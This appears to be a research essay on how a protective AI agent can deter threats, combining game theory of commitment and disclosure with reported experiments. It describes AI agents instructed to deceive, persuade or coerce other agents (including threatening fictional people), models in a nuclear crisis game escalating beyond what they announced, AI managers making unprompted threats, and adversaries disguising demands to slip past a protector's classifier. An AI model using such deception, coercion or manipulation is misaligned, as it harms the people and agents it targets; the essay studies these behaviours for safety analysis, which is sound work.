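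The United States has damaged its own record too. In the 1980s it secretly sold arms to Iran so that Iran would persuade its allies in Lebanon to release American hostages. Those allies released some hostages but kidnapped others, which gave them more people to trade. Jenkins also describes the 2014 release of Peter Theo Curtis, an American journalist held in Syria, after Qatar's government negotiated for him. Everyone involved denied that there had been a ransom, but many people suspected one. A party that really does refuse to make concessions can therefore lose credibility when a hostage's release is left unexplained.

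Bob could pay Alice in secret and keep a perfect public record. But Alice would know he had paid, and so would any copies of her with access to the same memory. She could sell the information to other threateners, or keep quiet so she could threaten him again herself. Bob could pay her extra for her silence, but he would then depend on a promise from the system that had just extorted him.

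## How present-day language models behave under threat

An adversary that faces a protective AI built on a language model can also look at how similar models behave in experiments. The experiments so far all test milder pressure than a rival threatening the lives of people whom the model guards. They measure how often models give in, and they give some idea of how well an adversary could have predicted how often they would.

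### Threats between AI agents

In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), Smith, Guo and colleagues report what they believe is the first experiment devoted to coercion between AI agents. The study comes from the Cooperative AI Foundation and several partner institutions. In each run, one agent (the influencer) tried to change the decision of another (the target). In three of the tasks, the target had to approve or reject a request with a real fault. The requests concerned workplace features that broke data protection rules, software with hidden flaws, and a scientific report with undisclosed departures from its registered plan.

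The researchers told the influencer to win approval by persuasion, deception or coercion. For comparison, they ran the tasks with an influencer that only presented the request and accepted the answer.

In the coercion runs, the influencer had extra tools for causing harm, such as filing complaints about the target's performance or taking actions that put a named person at risk. The scientific report's lead author was a fictional early-career researcher, Dr Mara Ellison, whose tenure depended on publication, and the influencer could report her to the consortium running the project. Nobody told the influencer that it had this leverage, so it had to discover it by looking up the project's status. The target received an automatic alert when the influencer filed a complaint, so it could see that the influencer was able to act on its threats.

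| Instruction to the influencer | Rise in approvals, all runs | Rise in approvals when the influencer did as told |
|---|---|---|
| Deceive | 31 points | 36 points |
| Persuade | 19 points | 18 points |
| Coerce | 6 points | 15 points |

Coercion had the smallest effect, partly because some influencers refused to use it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, refused in 95 per cent of its coercion runs. Excluding runs with refusals raises the estimated effect to 15 points, but the remaining runs cannot be fairly compared with the baseline. A method that avoids this problem gives an estimate between about 6 and 10 points.

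Even that rise may have little to do with the threats. The comparison runs ended at the target's first decision, while the others continued after a rejection, so targets under pressure had more chances to approve. Of the 943 approvals that followed a threat, 99.7 per cent came either at the target's first reply or after the influencer had also argued its case. False claims also appeared in 42 per cent of the coercion runs. Influencers that threatened more did not win approval more often. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never made a threat in these tasks and won approval 18 per cent of the time, the same rate as Kimi K2.6, which threatened in 98 per cent of its runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 threatened in every run and won approval 13 and 12 per cent of the time.

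The targets never gave a threat as their reason for approving. Smith and colleagues see two possible explanations. The arguments alone may have convinced the targets, or the targets may have given in to the threat and used the arguments to save face, as human negotiators sometimes do. The approval messages are consistent with both explanations, because the targets would cite the arguments in either case.

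When a target rejected a request after a threat, it named the coercion 80 per cent of the time and wrote 77 per cent of the time that the coercion had no bearing on its assessment. It did so even when rejection put the named person at risk. Threats sometimes backfired. In the data protection task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 approved nine percentage points less often when Gemini 3.1 Pro or Kimi K2.6 had instructions to coerce it.

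Ignoring threats is enough to deter them, because a threatener has no reason to threaten a target that ignores them. But these models had a rulebook that supplied the right answer, and they could apply it as if there had been no threat. A protector that must choose between its computing capacity and the lives of hostages cannot set the threat aside, because the threat is the main fact in the decision. It would need a reason to refuse that still holds when refusing is the more harmful choice. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced anything close to such a reason, with 13 per cent of its rejections including the statement that approving under coercion would itself be a failure.

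Lies worked much better than threats. In the deception runs, targets approved 43 per cent of the time when the influencer made a false claim and 27 per cent when it did not. In many of the other approvals in the software task, the influencer had claimed things it could not know, such as which traffic a company's servers would admit, and the target repeated them as fact. A protector that withstands open threats may therefore still give in to a rival that disguises its demand as a routine purchase or forges an order from the developer.

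### Giving up a meeting slot

In another of the study's tasks, which had no rulebook, two AI assistants acting for different managers had to agree on an hour for a meeting. Each manager's preferred hour clashed with the other's calendar, and only one hour was acceptable to both. Without pressure, the assistants nearly always settled on that hour.

In the coercion runs, the influencer could file a permanent review of the target's manager, which the manager's superiors would see. It could also report the target for misconduct, which might get the target suspended. This task is closer to a protector's position than the others are, because the target could spare the person it represented by giving something up. The table shows how often each target gave up the hour the influencer wanted.

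| Target | No pressure | Persuasion | Coercion | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1% | 13% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8% | 62% | 73% | 84% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1% | 47% | 79% | 82% |

Suppose Alice used the coercion figures as her estimates of how likely Bob is to yield. A rate of 13 per cent would deter her if she always carries out her threats, because her cut-off is then one third. But if she can back down after a refusal at a cost of $50, her cut-off falls to about 5 per cent, and the same rate would not deter her. The other two models' rates exceed even the 71 per cent cut-off that applies when Bob is certain to strike back.

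The averages hide large differences between influencers. In runs where the influencer used coercion as instructed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused all 40 times against both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 (40 runs each), but gave in to GPT-5.4 about one time in six. Gemma 4 gave in to GPT-5.4 about nine times in ten and to Grok 4.20 less than half the time. A threatener would therefore learn most from trials with an influencer that resembles itself. Forty refusals in a row are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a model that yields 5 per cent of the time would produce such a run about 13 per cent of the time. The result might therefore not deter a threatener that loses little by trying.

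When GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4 yielded, they may sometimes have been responding to the influencer's stubbornness rather than to threats. In the coercion runs, the researchers forbade the influencer to concede, and the two Claude models among the six influencers hardly ever threatened anyone. Every coercive technique the study tracked was associated with worse results for the influencer than ordinary negotiation, and escalation was associated with the worst. However, a configuration error limited the coercion runs to eight messages, while the other runs could last for 12. Every coercion run that ended without a meeting had reached this limit, so some of those targets might have yielded later.

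Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also firm against persuasion, but it offered the compromise hour in 94 per cent of the persuasion runs and only 27 per cent of the coercion runs. Holding out against coercion often left both managers worse off than the compromise would have, as 83 per cent of its coercion runs ended with no meeting.

The influencers' behaviour also matters to a protector, because it affects how many threats to expect. *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* summarises a 2026 benchmark by Compassion in Machine Learning (CaML). In the benchmark, a subordinate AI refuses to do a task, and CaML records whether the AI managing it makes threats without anyone suggesting them. Every developer's models did except Anthropic's. Threats were common when the instructions described the two AIs as manager and subordinate instead of as peers, but CaML found that this wording also made the models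 more likely to suspect a test. CaML has since run the benchmark on newer models, including Fable 5 and Opus 5. It does not measure whether models give in to threats.

### A nuclear crisis game

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) found that language models did not yield easily in a simulated nuclear crisis, although the scheduling results might suggest that many would. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation and forecast the other's next move. Each then announced an intended action and chose an actual one, which could differ. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

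No model chose any of the eight available concessions in 329 turns of play. The mildest action a model took was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7 per cent of choices. Opponents reduced their level of force after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes. Payne suggests that the models may have learned from training to escalate but not to give in, or that they may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

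OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and Google's Gemma 4 gave up the meeting slot most of the time, although an adversary that had seen only the head-of-state games might have expected them to refuse, as earlier models from the same companies had. They are different, smaller models, but the role probably matters too, because a model playing a head of state has a reason to look tough that an office assistant does not.

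The crisis game also shows how a record at low stakes can mislead. The table compares what Claude announced with what it did.

| Severity of Claude's action | Did what it announced | Did less | Did more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Middle | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| High | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Claude's announcements were reliable forecasts of its actions in the mild turns, but in the more dangerous turns it usually went further than it had announced. Part of this pattern follows from grouping the turns by the action taken, because a severe action is more likely than a mild one to exceed the announcement before it. Claude's opponents had this history in their memory of the game but did not adjust to it.

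GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four against other models. It won six of the eight games with a deadline. In one of these, against Gemini, it spent 18 turns building a record of restraint. On turn 18 it announced a nuclear show of force, short of using any weapons, but carried out only a conventional operation. On turn 19 it chose a large nuclear campaign, which the game's accident rule turned into all-out nuclear war. Gemini had forecast a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's habit of not doing what it announced. Claude made a similar mistake in another game. It was well ahead with one turn left after the current one. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat and not carried it out, and Claude took this as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then escalated and won.

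The models' predictions failed when the situation changed in a way that the record did not cover, but they were not generally poor. Across the open-ended games, Claude's predictions missed by an average of 85 points on a scale that runs up to 1,000. Payne cannot separate the effect of the deadlines from the rest of the scenarios that contained them. Still, threats against a protector usually come with a deadline, so a record of calm refusals over small demands with no time limit may be a poor guide to what the same system does when hostages will die in an hour.

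In both surprising cases, the models were tougher than expected. A threatener usually worries about the opposite, that a protector with a firm record is only pretending and will give in when the stakes rise. No model in these games did that. The results therefore give reason to doubt low-stakes records in general, but they do not show how often a firm model gives in. Language models have yet to be tested on reputation theory's central case, in which a protector refuses small threats to prepare for a large one.

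Payne also concludes that high mutual credibility sped up escalation. When Claude played against itself, each side expected the other to carry out its threats, and the game reached nuclear use by turn 4 and ended on turn 7. If this held generally, a protector that convinced rivals it would not yield would provoke them instead of deterring them. But each model played itself only once. GPT-5.2 also found its copy credible, and that game lasted the full 40 turns. The two copies of Gemini had little credibility with each other, and their game reached nuclear use on turn 1.

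The game differs from a hostage case in several ways. The players were competing for territory, and each could hurt the other. They moved at the same time, so neither had to accept or refuse a fixed demand. The instructions gave the leaders personalities, and in one scenario a player was told that its opportunity might not come again. No concession would have freed a hostage, so the models never had to choose between protecting what they were defending and sparing the people a refusal would harm.

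### How much depends on the wording

Small changes in a model's instructions can affect how it responds to threats as much as the choice of model does. For *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) wrote 101 scenarios, including one in which a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless its owner buys an advertisement. In preliminary tests, some models seemed never to give in, so the researchers lengthened the instructions to get more varied behaviour for their main experiment. The rates of yielding they then measured reflect these longer instructions. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now several generations old.

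Oddly, even strong models in the preliminary tests often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. A pointless threat might be to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas unless the target ends an advertising campaign. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that the models learned this from human writing, in which people rarely threaten to do something the other side doesn't mind. A reader who comes across a strange threat therefore assumes there is a reason to fear it.

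The threat game assumes that a larger threatened harm makes yielding more likely, so it would poorly predict the behavior of a model that responds to the form of a threat and ignores its content. Alice could win a concession from such a model without being able to do any damage, and building shelters for the protected people would not make the model less likely to yield. A protector that mistook an honest offer for a threat would miss useful trades. *How LLMs distinguish threats from offers*, a forthcoming paper by Karbing, Torr and Hammond that Smith and colleagues cite, studies how models reason about this distinction.

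Framing also had a strong effect in a diplomatic setting. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) had eight models play a game about pressure between allies over who controls Greenland. In the English-language games, instructions that stressed Greenland's right to self-determination and the rules of international law that no state may set aside sharply reduced escalation, back to near the baseline.

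An adversary usually cannot see a protector's standing instructions. If Alice knows which model Bob runs on, she can buy access to the same model, or download it if the developer has released its weights, and threaten it thousands of times in private. She would learn how it behaves under her own instructions, but not under Bob's, unless his developer shows her Bob's instructions and proves that he is using them.

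### Published behaviour policies

Some developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). A protector's developer could write a refusal to yield to threats into such a document, and a threatener could read it there. The threatener would still need evidence that the model follows the policy.

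Smith and colleagues gave each target its own instructions, so their tasks allow a rough comparison of written rules with behaviour. Under the software reviewer's policy, urgency, business pressure and consequences for the organisation had no bearing on how serious a flaw was, which is close to a written policy of refusing to yield. The data protection reviewer had much looser instructions to interpret the rules reasonably and give some gaps the benefit of the doubt. Telling the influencer to coerce raised approvals by about 14 points in the software task and had no detectable effect in the data protection task, although the instructions alone would have led a reader to expect coercion to work better on the data protection reviewer.

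The strict rule did not necessarily backfire, because the tasks differed in many other ways and the extra approvals may have come from arguments rather than threats. But the rule was a poor predictor of which target would change its decision under pressure.

A general policy also leaves room for interpretation. One of OpenAI's stated goals is to prevent its models from causing serious harm to users or others. If a protector refuses a demand and the threatener then kills hostages, the threatener has caused the deaths, so this goal gives the protector no reason to yield. But a model might also count harm it could have prevented, in which case the goal would favour yielding. OpenAI says the document's preamble should help to resolve ambiguous cases, so an adversary would have to predict how the model applies broad aims to a situation its developers may never have considered. A specific rule,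 such as never transferring computing capacity to anyone who has threatened the protected people, would make the model's behaviour easier to predict and test.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec a formal framework for model behaviour. The Spec also contains promises about the company's own conduct that nobody can check by measuring how a model behaves. For example, OpenAI promises that in its own products, such as ChatGPT, it will never use system messages (standing instructions to the model) to deliberately compromise the model's objectivity. A protector's developer could similarly promise never to order the protector to yield. This would address a threatener's hope of pressuring the developer, but the promise would not be credible unless the developer stood to lose something by breaking it.

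Developers also revise these documents. OpenAI replaced its October 2025 version that December, so a threatener that had tested a model against the old text would have needed to check whether the new one still contained the rule.

Publishing a policy is still useful because outsiders can test it. If a developer states the exact demands that its protector will refuse, independent testers can make those demands under many different instructions and report every concession. Their results would be more informative than the policy itself or a few successful demonstrations chosen by the developer, especially if the protector cannot tell a test from ordinary work.

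## Whether secrecy weakens deterrence

Publishing a protective AI's policy, or letting outsiders test it, also lets potential threateners study it. But if the developer keeps the policy secret, a threatener that doesn't know the AI will refuse has no reason to hold back.

### The hidden refuser

If Alice can find out nothing about Bob's policy, it cannot affect her decision to threaten him. She has to treat him as an average protector, just as she does when every protector makes the same announcement. If she always carries out her threats, her cut-off is a one-third chance that he will yield. When only 60 of 100 protectors are genuine refusers, that chance is 40%, so she threatens Bob even if he is one of them. When 70 are genuine, it is 30%, so she leaves him alone, but only because enough of the other protectors are genuine.

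The doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove* fails to deter an attack because the Soviets have kept it secret. The Soviet ambassador explains that his premier meant to announce it the following Monday, but an American bomber attack is already under way.

The Soviet Union built a less extreme version, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, the system, once activated, used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not reach the country's leaders, it treated them as dead and passed the authority to launch to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. Unlike the machine in the film, it left the final decision to a person.

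Perimeter went on duty in 1985, but the Soviet government never announced it. The American analyst Bruce Blair described it in The New York Times in October 1993, almost two years after the Soviet Union broke up. Unless American intelligence had discovered it earlier, Perimeter could not have deterred a surprise attack on the Soviet Union. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system, later described another purpose. Leaders who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, instead of launching at once for fear of losing the chance to retaliate. That benefit did not depend on what the Americans knew. Similarly, a secret policy of refusing could stop Bob's developer from paying in a panic, but it would not prevent the threat.

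### When the evidence contains mistakes

Alice will often have some evidence about Bob, but it may be wrong. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) found that even a slight chance of such an error can remove the advantage of committing first.

Suppose, for example, that one threatener in 20 cannot be deterred. Bob's developer builds him either to refuse or to yield, and the other threateners read his code before they act. If they never misread it, refusing is better. Only the undeterrable threateners threaten Bob, and he loses an average of $500 per threatener ($10,000 ÷ 20). If he yields, everyone threatens him and he loses $1,000 to each.

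Suppose that 1 per cent of readings are wrong, and that everyone expects the developer to choose refusal. Alice reads Bob's code, and it appears to make him yield. Because she is sure that he refuses, she concludes that she has misread it and leaves him alone. But if she leaves him alone whatever she reads, the developer does better to build him to yield, contrary to what everyone expects. Bob would then pay only the threateners who cannot be deterred, and would lose an average of $50 instead of $500.

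The opposite expectation, that Bob yields, is self-fulfilling. If Alice is sure that Bob yields, she dismisses any sign of refusal as a misreading and threatens him. A developer that built Bob to refuse would then lose $10,000 instead of $1,000, so the developer builds Bob to yield. This reasoning holds for any nonzero chance of a misreading, however small.

In reply, *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) showed that Bagwell's conclusion holds only if the players never choose at random. If the developer sometimes builds a yielder, Alice cannot be sure of the design in advance, so she learns something from her reading. The paper proved that when errors are rare enough, Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium with random choices that comes close to the error-free result. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger,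 1996) found more generally that at least one outcome of the error-free game survives small errors, except in games with special coincidences in the payoffs.

Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, calculated that Bagwell's example has three solutions when readings are 99 per cent accurate. The threat game also has three.

| Outcome when 1% of readings are wrong | How often the developer builds a refuser | Bob's average loss |
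|---|---|---|
| Alice threatens whatever she reads | never | $1,000 |
| Alice usually threatens | 2% | $991 |
| Alice usually leaves Bob alone | 99.5% | $551 |

In the last outcome, Alice never threatens after a reading of "refuse" and threatens 53 per cent of the time after a reading of "yield". She sometimes holds back after "yield" because refusers are so common that this reading is twice as likely to be wrong as right.

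This outcome requires accurate evidence. Turocy shows that in Bagwell's example, a high rate of commitment remains possible as long as at least three quarters of readings are correct. In the threat game, the minimum is about 95.2 per cent, because a misreading that leads to a threat costs a refuser $10,000.

Theorists disagree about which outcome to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory selects the one with a high rate of commitment. In *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996) call such a theory unusual because it rejects an outcome in which each player would lose by switching and selects one in which the players are indifferent. Laboratory experiments are more encouraging. In *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014) report that second movers tended to ignore small amounts of noise and respond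 to what they saw, and that first movers took advantage of this.

Commitment can also work without random choice if Alice is unsure about the developer's motives. *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information* (Maggi, 1999) analyses games in which the side that commits knows something about itself that the other side does not. Suppose three in 100 developers always build refusers, perhaps because they expect one payment to bring endless demands, and one in 100 always builds a yielder. The other 96 choose whichever design loses less.

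Alice can no longer dismiss a reading that surprises her. If the reading is "yield", Bob may come from the developer that always builds yielders, so she threatens him. If it is "refuse", he may come from one of the three developers that always build refusers. This is likely enough to deter her even if she expects the other 96 to build yielders. The only stable outcome is therefore for those 96 to build refusers, which lose about $595 on average, while yielders would lose about $990.

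Maggi's assumption probably fits AI protectors better than Bagwell's does. Developers have different aims and training can go wrong, so a threatener would rarely be certain of a protector's design before examining it. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer likewise argue that the rationality, preferences and beliefs of people and firms are always somewhat uncertain.

Uncertainty about motives does not help deterrence if a pretender can produce the same evidence as an AI that will really refuse. Adolph and Wolfstetter added imperfectly observed commitments to the chain-store game, in which a chain may start price wars to keep rivals out. One type of chain can bind itself to a plan, while the other can only announce one. Rivals receive a slightly unreliable report of the plan but cannot tell which type they face. The unbound chain loses nothing by announcing a plan, so it announces whatever the bound one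 does. Rivals then enter every market, and neither type fights them. The small error in the report has this effect because chains in the model fight only to deter entry. An AI making threats would be in a similar position to the rivals if it saw only announcements, but evidence about the program Bob is running would be harder for a pretender to copy.

Bob can also deter threateners who cannot see his policy if enough others can. Suppose some deterrable threateners can read his code perfectly and the rest cannot read it at all. If everyone expects Bob to refuse, a developer that secretly built him to yield would attract threats from those who can read his code. Building him to refuse remains the developer's better choice if these readers make up more than about 47 per cent of deterrable threateners. The rest can work this out and leave Bob alone too. However, the outcome in which everyone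 expects Bob to yield also stays stable until about 95 per cent of deterrable threateners can read his code.

A threatener that is sure what it will find in a protector's code has no reason to spend effort reading it. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that in many standard games, if observing a commitment takes even a little effort, the payoffs are the same as if nobody could observe it. Commitment regains its value if the players are less than perfectly rational, which is probably true of any AI system built on a language model.

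### When silence counts against a protector

If a protector could easily prove that it refuses threats, a threatener may wonder why it hasn't. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a standard result called unravelling, in which players who can prove private information about themselves often end up acting as if everyone had disclosed everything.

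If 100 protectors fall into four groups of 25, which yield to 0, 20, 40 and 60 per cent of threats, the average is 30 per cent. This is just below Alice's cut-off, so she threatens none of them while they all stay silent. But the protectors that never yield have reason to prove it, because this would also deter threateners that lose only $50 by walking away. Once they do, the average among the silent rises to 40 per cent and Alice starts to threaten them. The 20 per cent group then proves its rate to escape her threats, and the average among the rest rises to 50 per cent. The remaining protectors gain nothing from proving their rates, because both rates are above her cut-off. Alice is now right to take silence as a sign that a protector may well yield.

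The cost of proof can keep this process from starting. If nearly all threateners resemble Alice, the firmest protectors are already safe and may not think the extra protection is worth even a modest fee. Cost matters less once threats have begun, because a genuine refuser would pay up to $10,000 for a proof that prevented one.

Alice can also infer less from Bob's silence if she is unsure whether he could have produced a proof. His decisions may come from a neural network too large for anyone to prove much about. Suppose 80 of 100 protectors are genuine refusers, and 30 of them can prove it and do. Of the 70 silent protectors, 50 are genuine, or 71 per cent, so Alice leaves them alone. If 50 can prove it and do, only 30 of the remaining 50 are genuine, or 60 per cent, so she threatens all 50 silent protectors. Better methods of proof can therefore harm genuine refusers that cannot yet use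 them.

Being able to disclose evidence can even harm people who would rather the other side not learn everything about them. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) shows that, in some equilibria, they are worse off than if they had no way to disclose evidence.

### What a protector has reason to hide

An AI that would refuse to yield may still choose not to prove it, because the proof would reveal something else. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of a country that demands territory from a neighbour without knowing how strong the neighbour's army is. The neighbour also has a weak point in one of two places, and the first country does not know which. It will not guess, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one. If its inspectors visited to assess the army, they would also discover the weak point. A strong neighbour therefore keeps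 the inspectors out, and the two countries go to war if the first thought its neighbour was probably weak.

Bob's files might contain evidence that he will not yield to threats, along with the addresses of the people he guards and a list of unfixed faults in his network. DiGiovanni and Clifton warn that when an agent shares its source code, its counterpart may be able to read the agent's private information without revealing any in return. Full disclosure would also let Alice search in private for a disguised demand that Bob would accept.

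Uncertainty can also deter threats without a binding promise. In 2008 the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström modelled a small country that may have weapons of mass destruction and refuses to admit inspectors. A stronger rival may hold back because it can't rule out that the country has them. The ambiguity partly replaces the weapons, so the small country has less reason to acquire them.

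A protector may also be tempted to stay ambiguous about whether it would pay. Suppose 70 of 100 protectors are genuine refusers, so Alice threatens none of the 100, and one threatener in 20 is undeterrable. A pretender in this group pays only the undeterrable threateners and loses $50 on average, while a genuine refuser loses $500. Bob would therefore do better to stay silent and keep the option of paying, but every other developer has the same incentive. If four of the 70 genuine refusers become pretenders, the share that refuses falls below two thirds and Alice threatens everyone. Ambiguity protects Bob only while something else keeps enough other protectors refusing to pay.

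The same ambiguity can also deter one adversary and provoke another. Saddam Hussein told an FBI interviewer in 2004 that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about the consequences of keeping United Nations inspectors out. Uncertainty about Iraq's weapons may have restrained Iran, but it helped the United States justify its 2003 invasion. Likewise, a doubt about Bob that deters a threatener with a high cut-off may encourage one with a low cut-off.

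A very cautious threatener would be deterred even without evidence that its target would refuse. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) considers a player that judges each action by its worst possible result. If Alice reasoned this way, she would never threaten a silent Bob, because she might lose $500 and could avoid that risk by leaving him alone. Revealing that he would yield could only hurt him. In one of the paper's examples, though, a player raises its payoff from 2 to 3 by truthfully revealing what it will do, because the cautious player then makes a different move.

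### The case against relying on secrecy

Security engineers generally distrust systems that are safe only while their design is secret, an approach they call security by obscurity. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. An army can replace a stolen key quickly, but replacing a cipher may take years.

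A pretender that hides its willingness to yield depends on obscurity in this sense. If the secret has a 10 per cent chance of leaking each year, it will more likely than not leak within seven years. The pretender may not find out until somebody threatens it. A genuine refuser has less to fear from a leak, because revealing that its refusal is real would help to deter threats. It needs to hide only the weaknesses that a rival could exploit.

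Outside testers can find those weaknesses before a rival does. In the earlier example, one disguised demand in 1,000 got past Bob's classifier for separating trades from threats, and Alice had a 95 per cent chance of finding one in 3,000 private tests. If outside testers helped the developer remove nine tenths of these errors, her chance would fall to 26 per cent. If the developer also kept the classifier secret, she would have to try her disguises on Bob himself, with a one in 10,000 chance of success each time. Showing the classifier to a few trusted testers could therefore give Bob most of the benefit of openness without helping Alice.

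Even so, the most important protection should not depend on the secret. If a separate program enforces the purchasing rule described earlier, with its fixed list of suppliers, a stolen classifier is of little use to Alice. The supplier list can be public, while passwords and signing keys stay secret because the developer can change them if they leak.

### How much Alice needs to see

Duclaux and colleagues model partial transparency, between secrecy and full disclosure, by giving each program a set of probabilities about which opponent it faces instead of the opponent's code. They measure transparency on a scale from 0, where the probabilities give no information about the opponent, to 1, where they identify it exactly. They also vary the programs' caution, which is how likely it must be that the opponent is suitable before a program cooperates.

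The study tested eight programs in the prisoner's dilemma and simulated populations in which higher-scoring programs became more common. Cooperation rose abruptly with transparency, except in some narrow ranges where transparency was low. When programs had to be 80 per cent sure, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 led to mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. When programs had to be only 50 per cent sure, the threshold was 0.14 if the information was about behaviour and 0.07 if it was about the text of the code. Programs that had to be certain needed full transparency.

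The threat game has a similar threshold. Suppose 60 of 100 protectors would refuse and the other 40 would yield, and Alice has a test that identifies each kind with the same accuracy. If that accuracy is below about 57 per cent, she threatens all 100, because even a protector that the test labels "refuse" is likely enough to yield to make the threat worthwhile. Just above 57 per cent, she stops threatening the protectors labelled "refuse", and the number of genuine refusers that suffer the harm drops from 60 to about 26.

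But the results for cooperation only partly apply to threats. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players gain when transparency lets them escape mutual defection. In the threat game, more transparency on both sides could help either one. A theorem of Duclaux and colleagues implies that the outcome in which Alice threatens and Bob pays is stable at every level of transparency, though more transparency may still make that outcome less likely.

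What Alice sees must also be closely connected to what Bob does under threat. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has "undetectable deviations" if it can always switch to a program that acts differently but looks the same to its opponent. If both players can do this, partial transparency adds no stable outcomes in definite actions beyond those of the ordinary game. In their example, a player observes its opponent's program only on a set of test inputs, so the program can behave differently on any other input. Alice could learn more from a short proof about the program that controls Bob's money than from any number of such tests, even if everything else about him stayed hidden.

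### Proving the refusal and hiding the rest

Bob's developer can prove that Bob refuses threats while keeping other information secret, for example with a zero-knowledge proof. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) describes a related idea, in which a designer can commit to a hidden rule and later run it so that others would detect any departure from it.

DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest two other methods. A developer could divide an agent into modules and reveal the code that determines its strategy but not the code that holds its private information. Or each side could put a copy of its agent in a secure box, where the copies can read each other's full code but may report only what the agents have agreed to disclose and what they will do. If a copy tries to send anything else out, the box deletes its contents. The box needs no judge, because the agents and their copies make all the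 decisions, but both sides must trust its security.

Some information is worth sharing only with a counterpart that will not misuse it. DiGiovanni and Clifton propose programs that disclose private information only if the other side's program discloses its own and acts as agreed. In their example, the strong country could reveal both its army and its weak point to a neighbour whose program was bound to accept a peaceful division and leave the weak point alone. The two countries would then avoid the war.

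They prove that such programs can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others tried to punish it. In the threat game, this includes the outcome in which Bob pays $1,000, so conditional disclosure does not by itself favour the protector. Bob would also have to read Alice's program to check the condition, which would let her show him that she is committed to carrying out her threat. His developer could have a separate program with no influence over the contested resources do this check. Bob should attach no such condition to his proof of refusal, because a threatener may have little interest in bargaining for evidence that it should leave him alone.

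A certificate from an outside inspector could also replace full disclosure, but only if AIs that would yield to threats cannot get one. In *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, Li (2026) studied borrowers whose promises to repay are believable only if they own enough property for a court to seize. If lenders cannot see what each borrower owns, every borrower does only as well as the one with the least property would under full disclosure. A credit rating helps only if it rules out the borrowers with the least property, and each borrower then gets terms that suit the member of its rating band who owns the least.

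Alice judges an unknown protector by the average, so one bad case affects her less than it affects Li's lenders. But if she can walk away for $50, one pretender among 20 certified protectors is enough to make threats profitable. A certificate that pretenders cannot obtain would therefore be more useful than one that distinguishes fairly firm protectors from very firm ones.

Proving only some refusals can restart the unravelling. If Bob proves that he will never hand over computing capacity but proves nothing about passwords, Alice may conclude that he would give up a password. His developer could avoid this by proving the broad rule described earlier, that no threatener gains anything from a threat, but that is harder to prove than a ban on particular concessions.

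The developer may also want to hide an exception, such as one that lets Bob pay if a threat endangers a hospital. If Alice thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a secret exception covers her demand, Bob's proof still deters her if she always carries out her threats, but not if she can drop a threat at a cost of $50.
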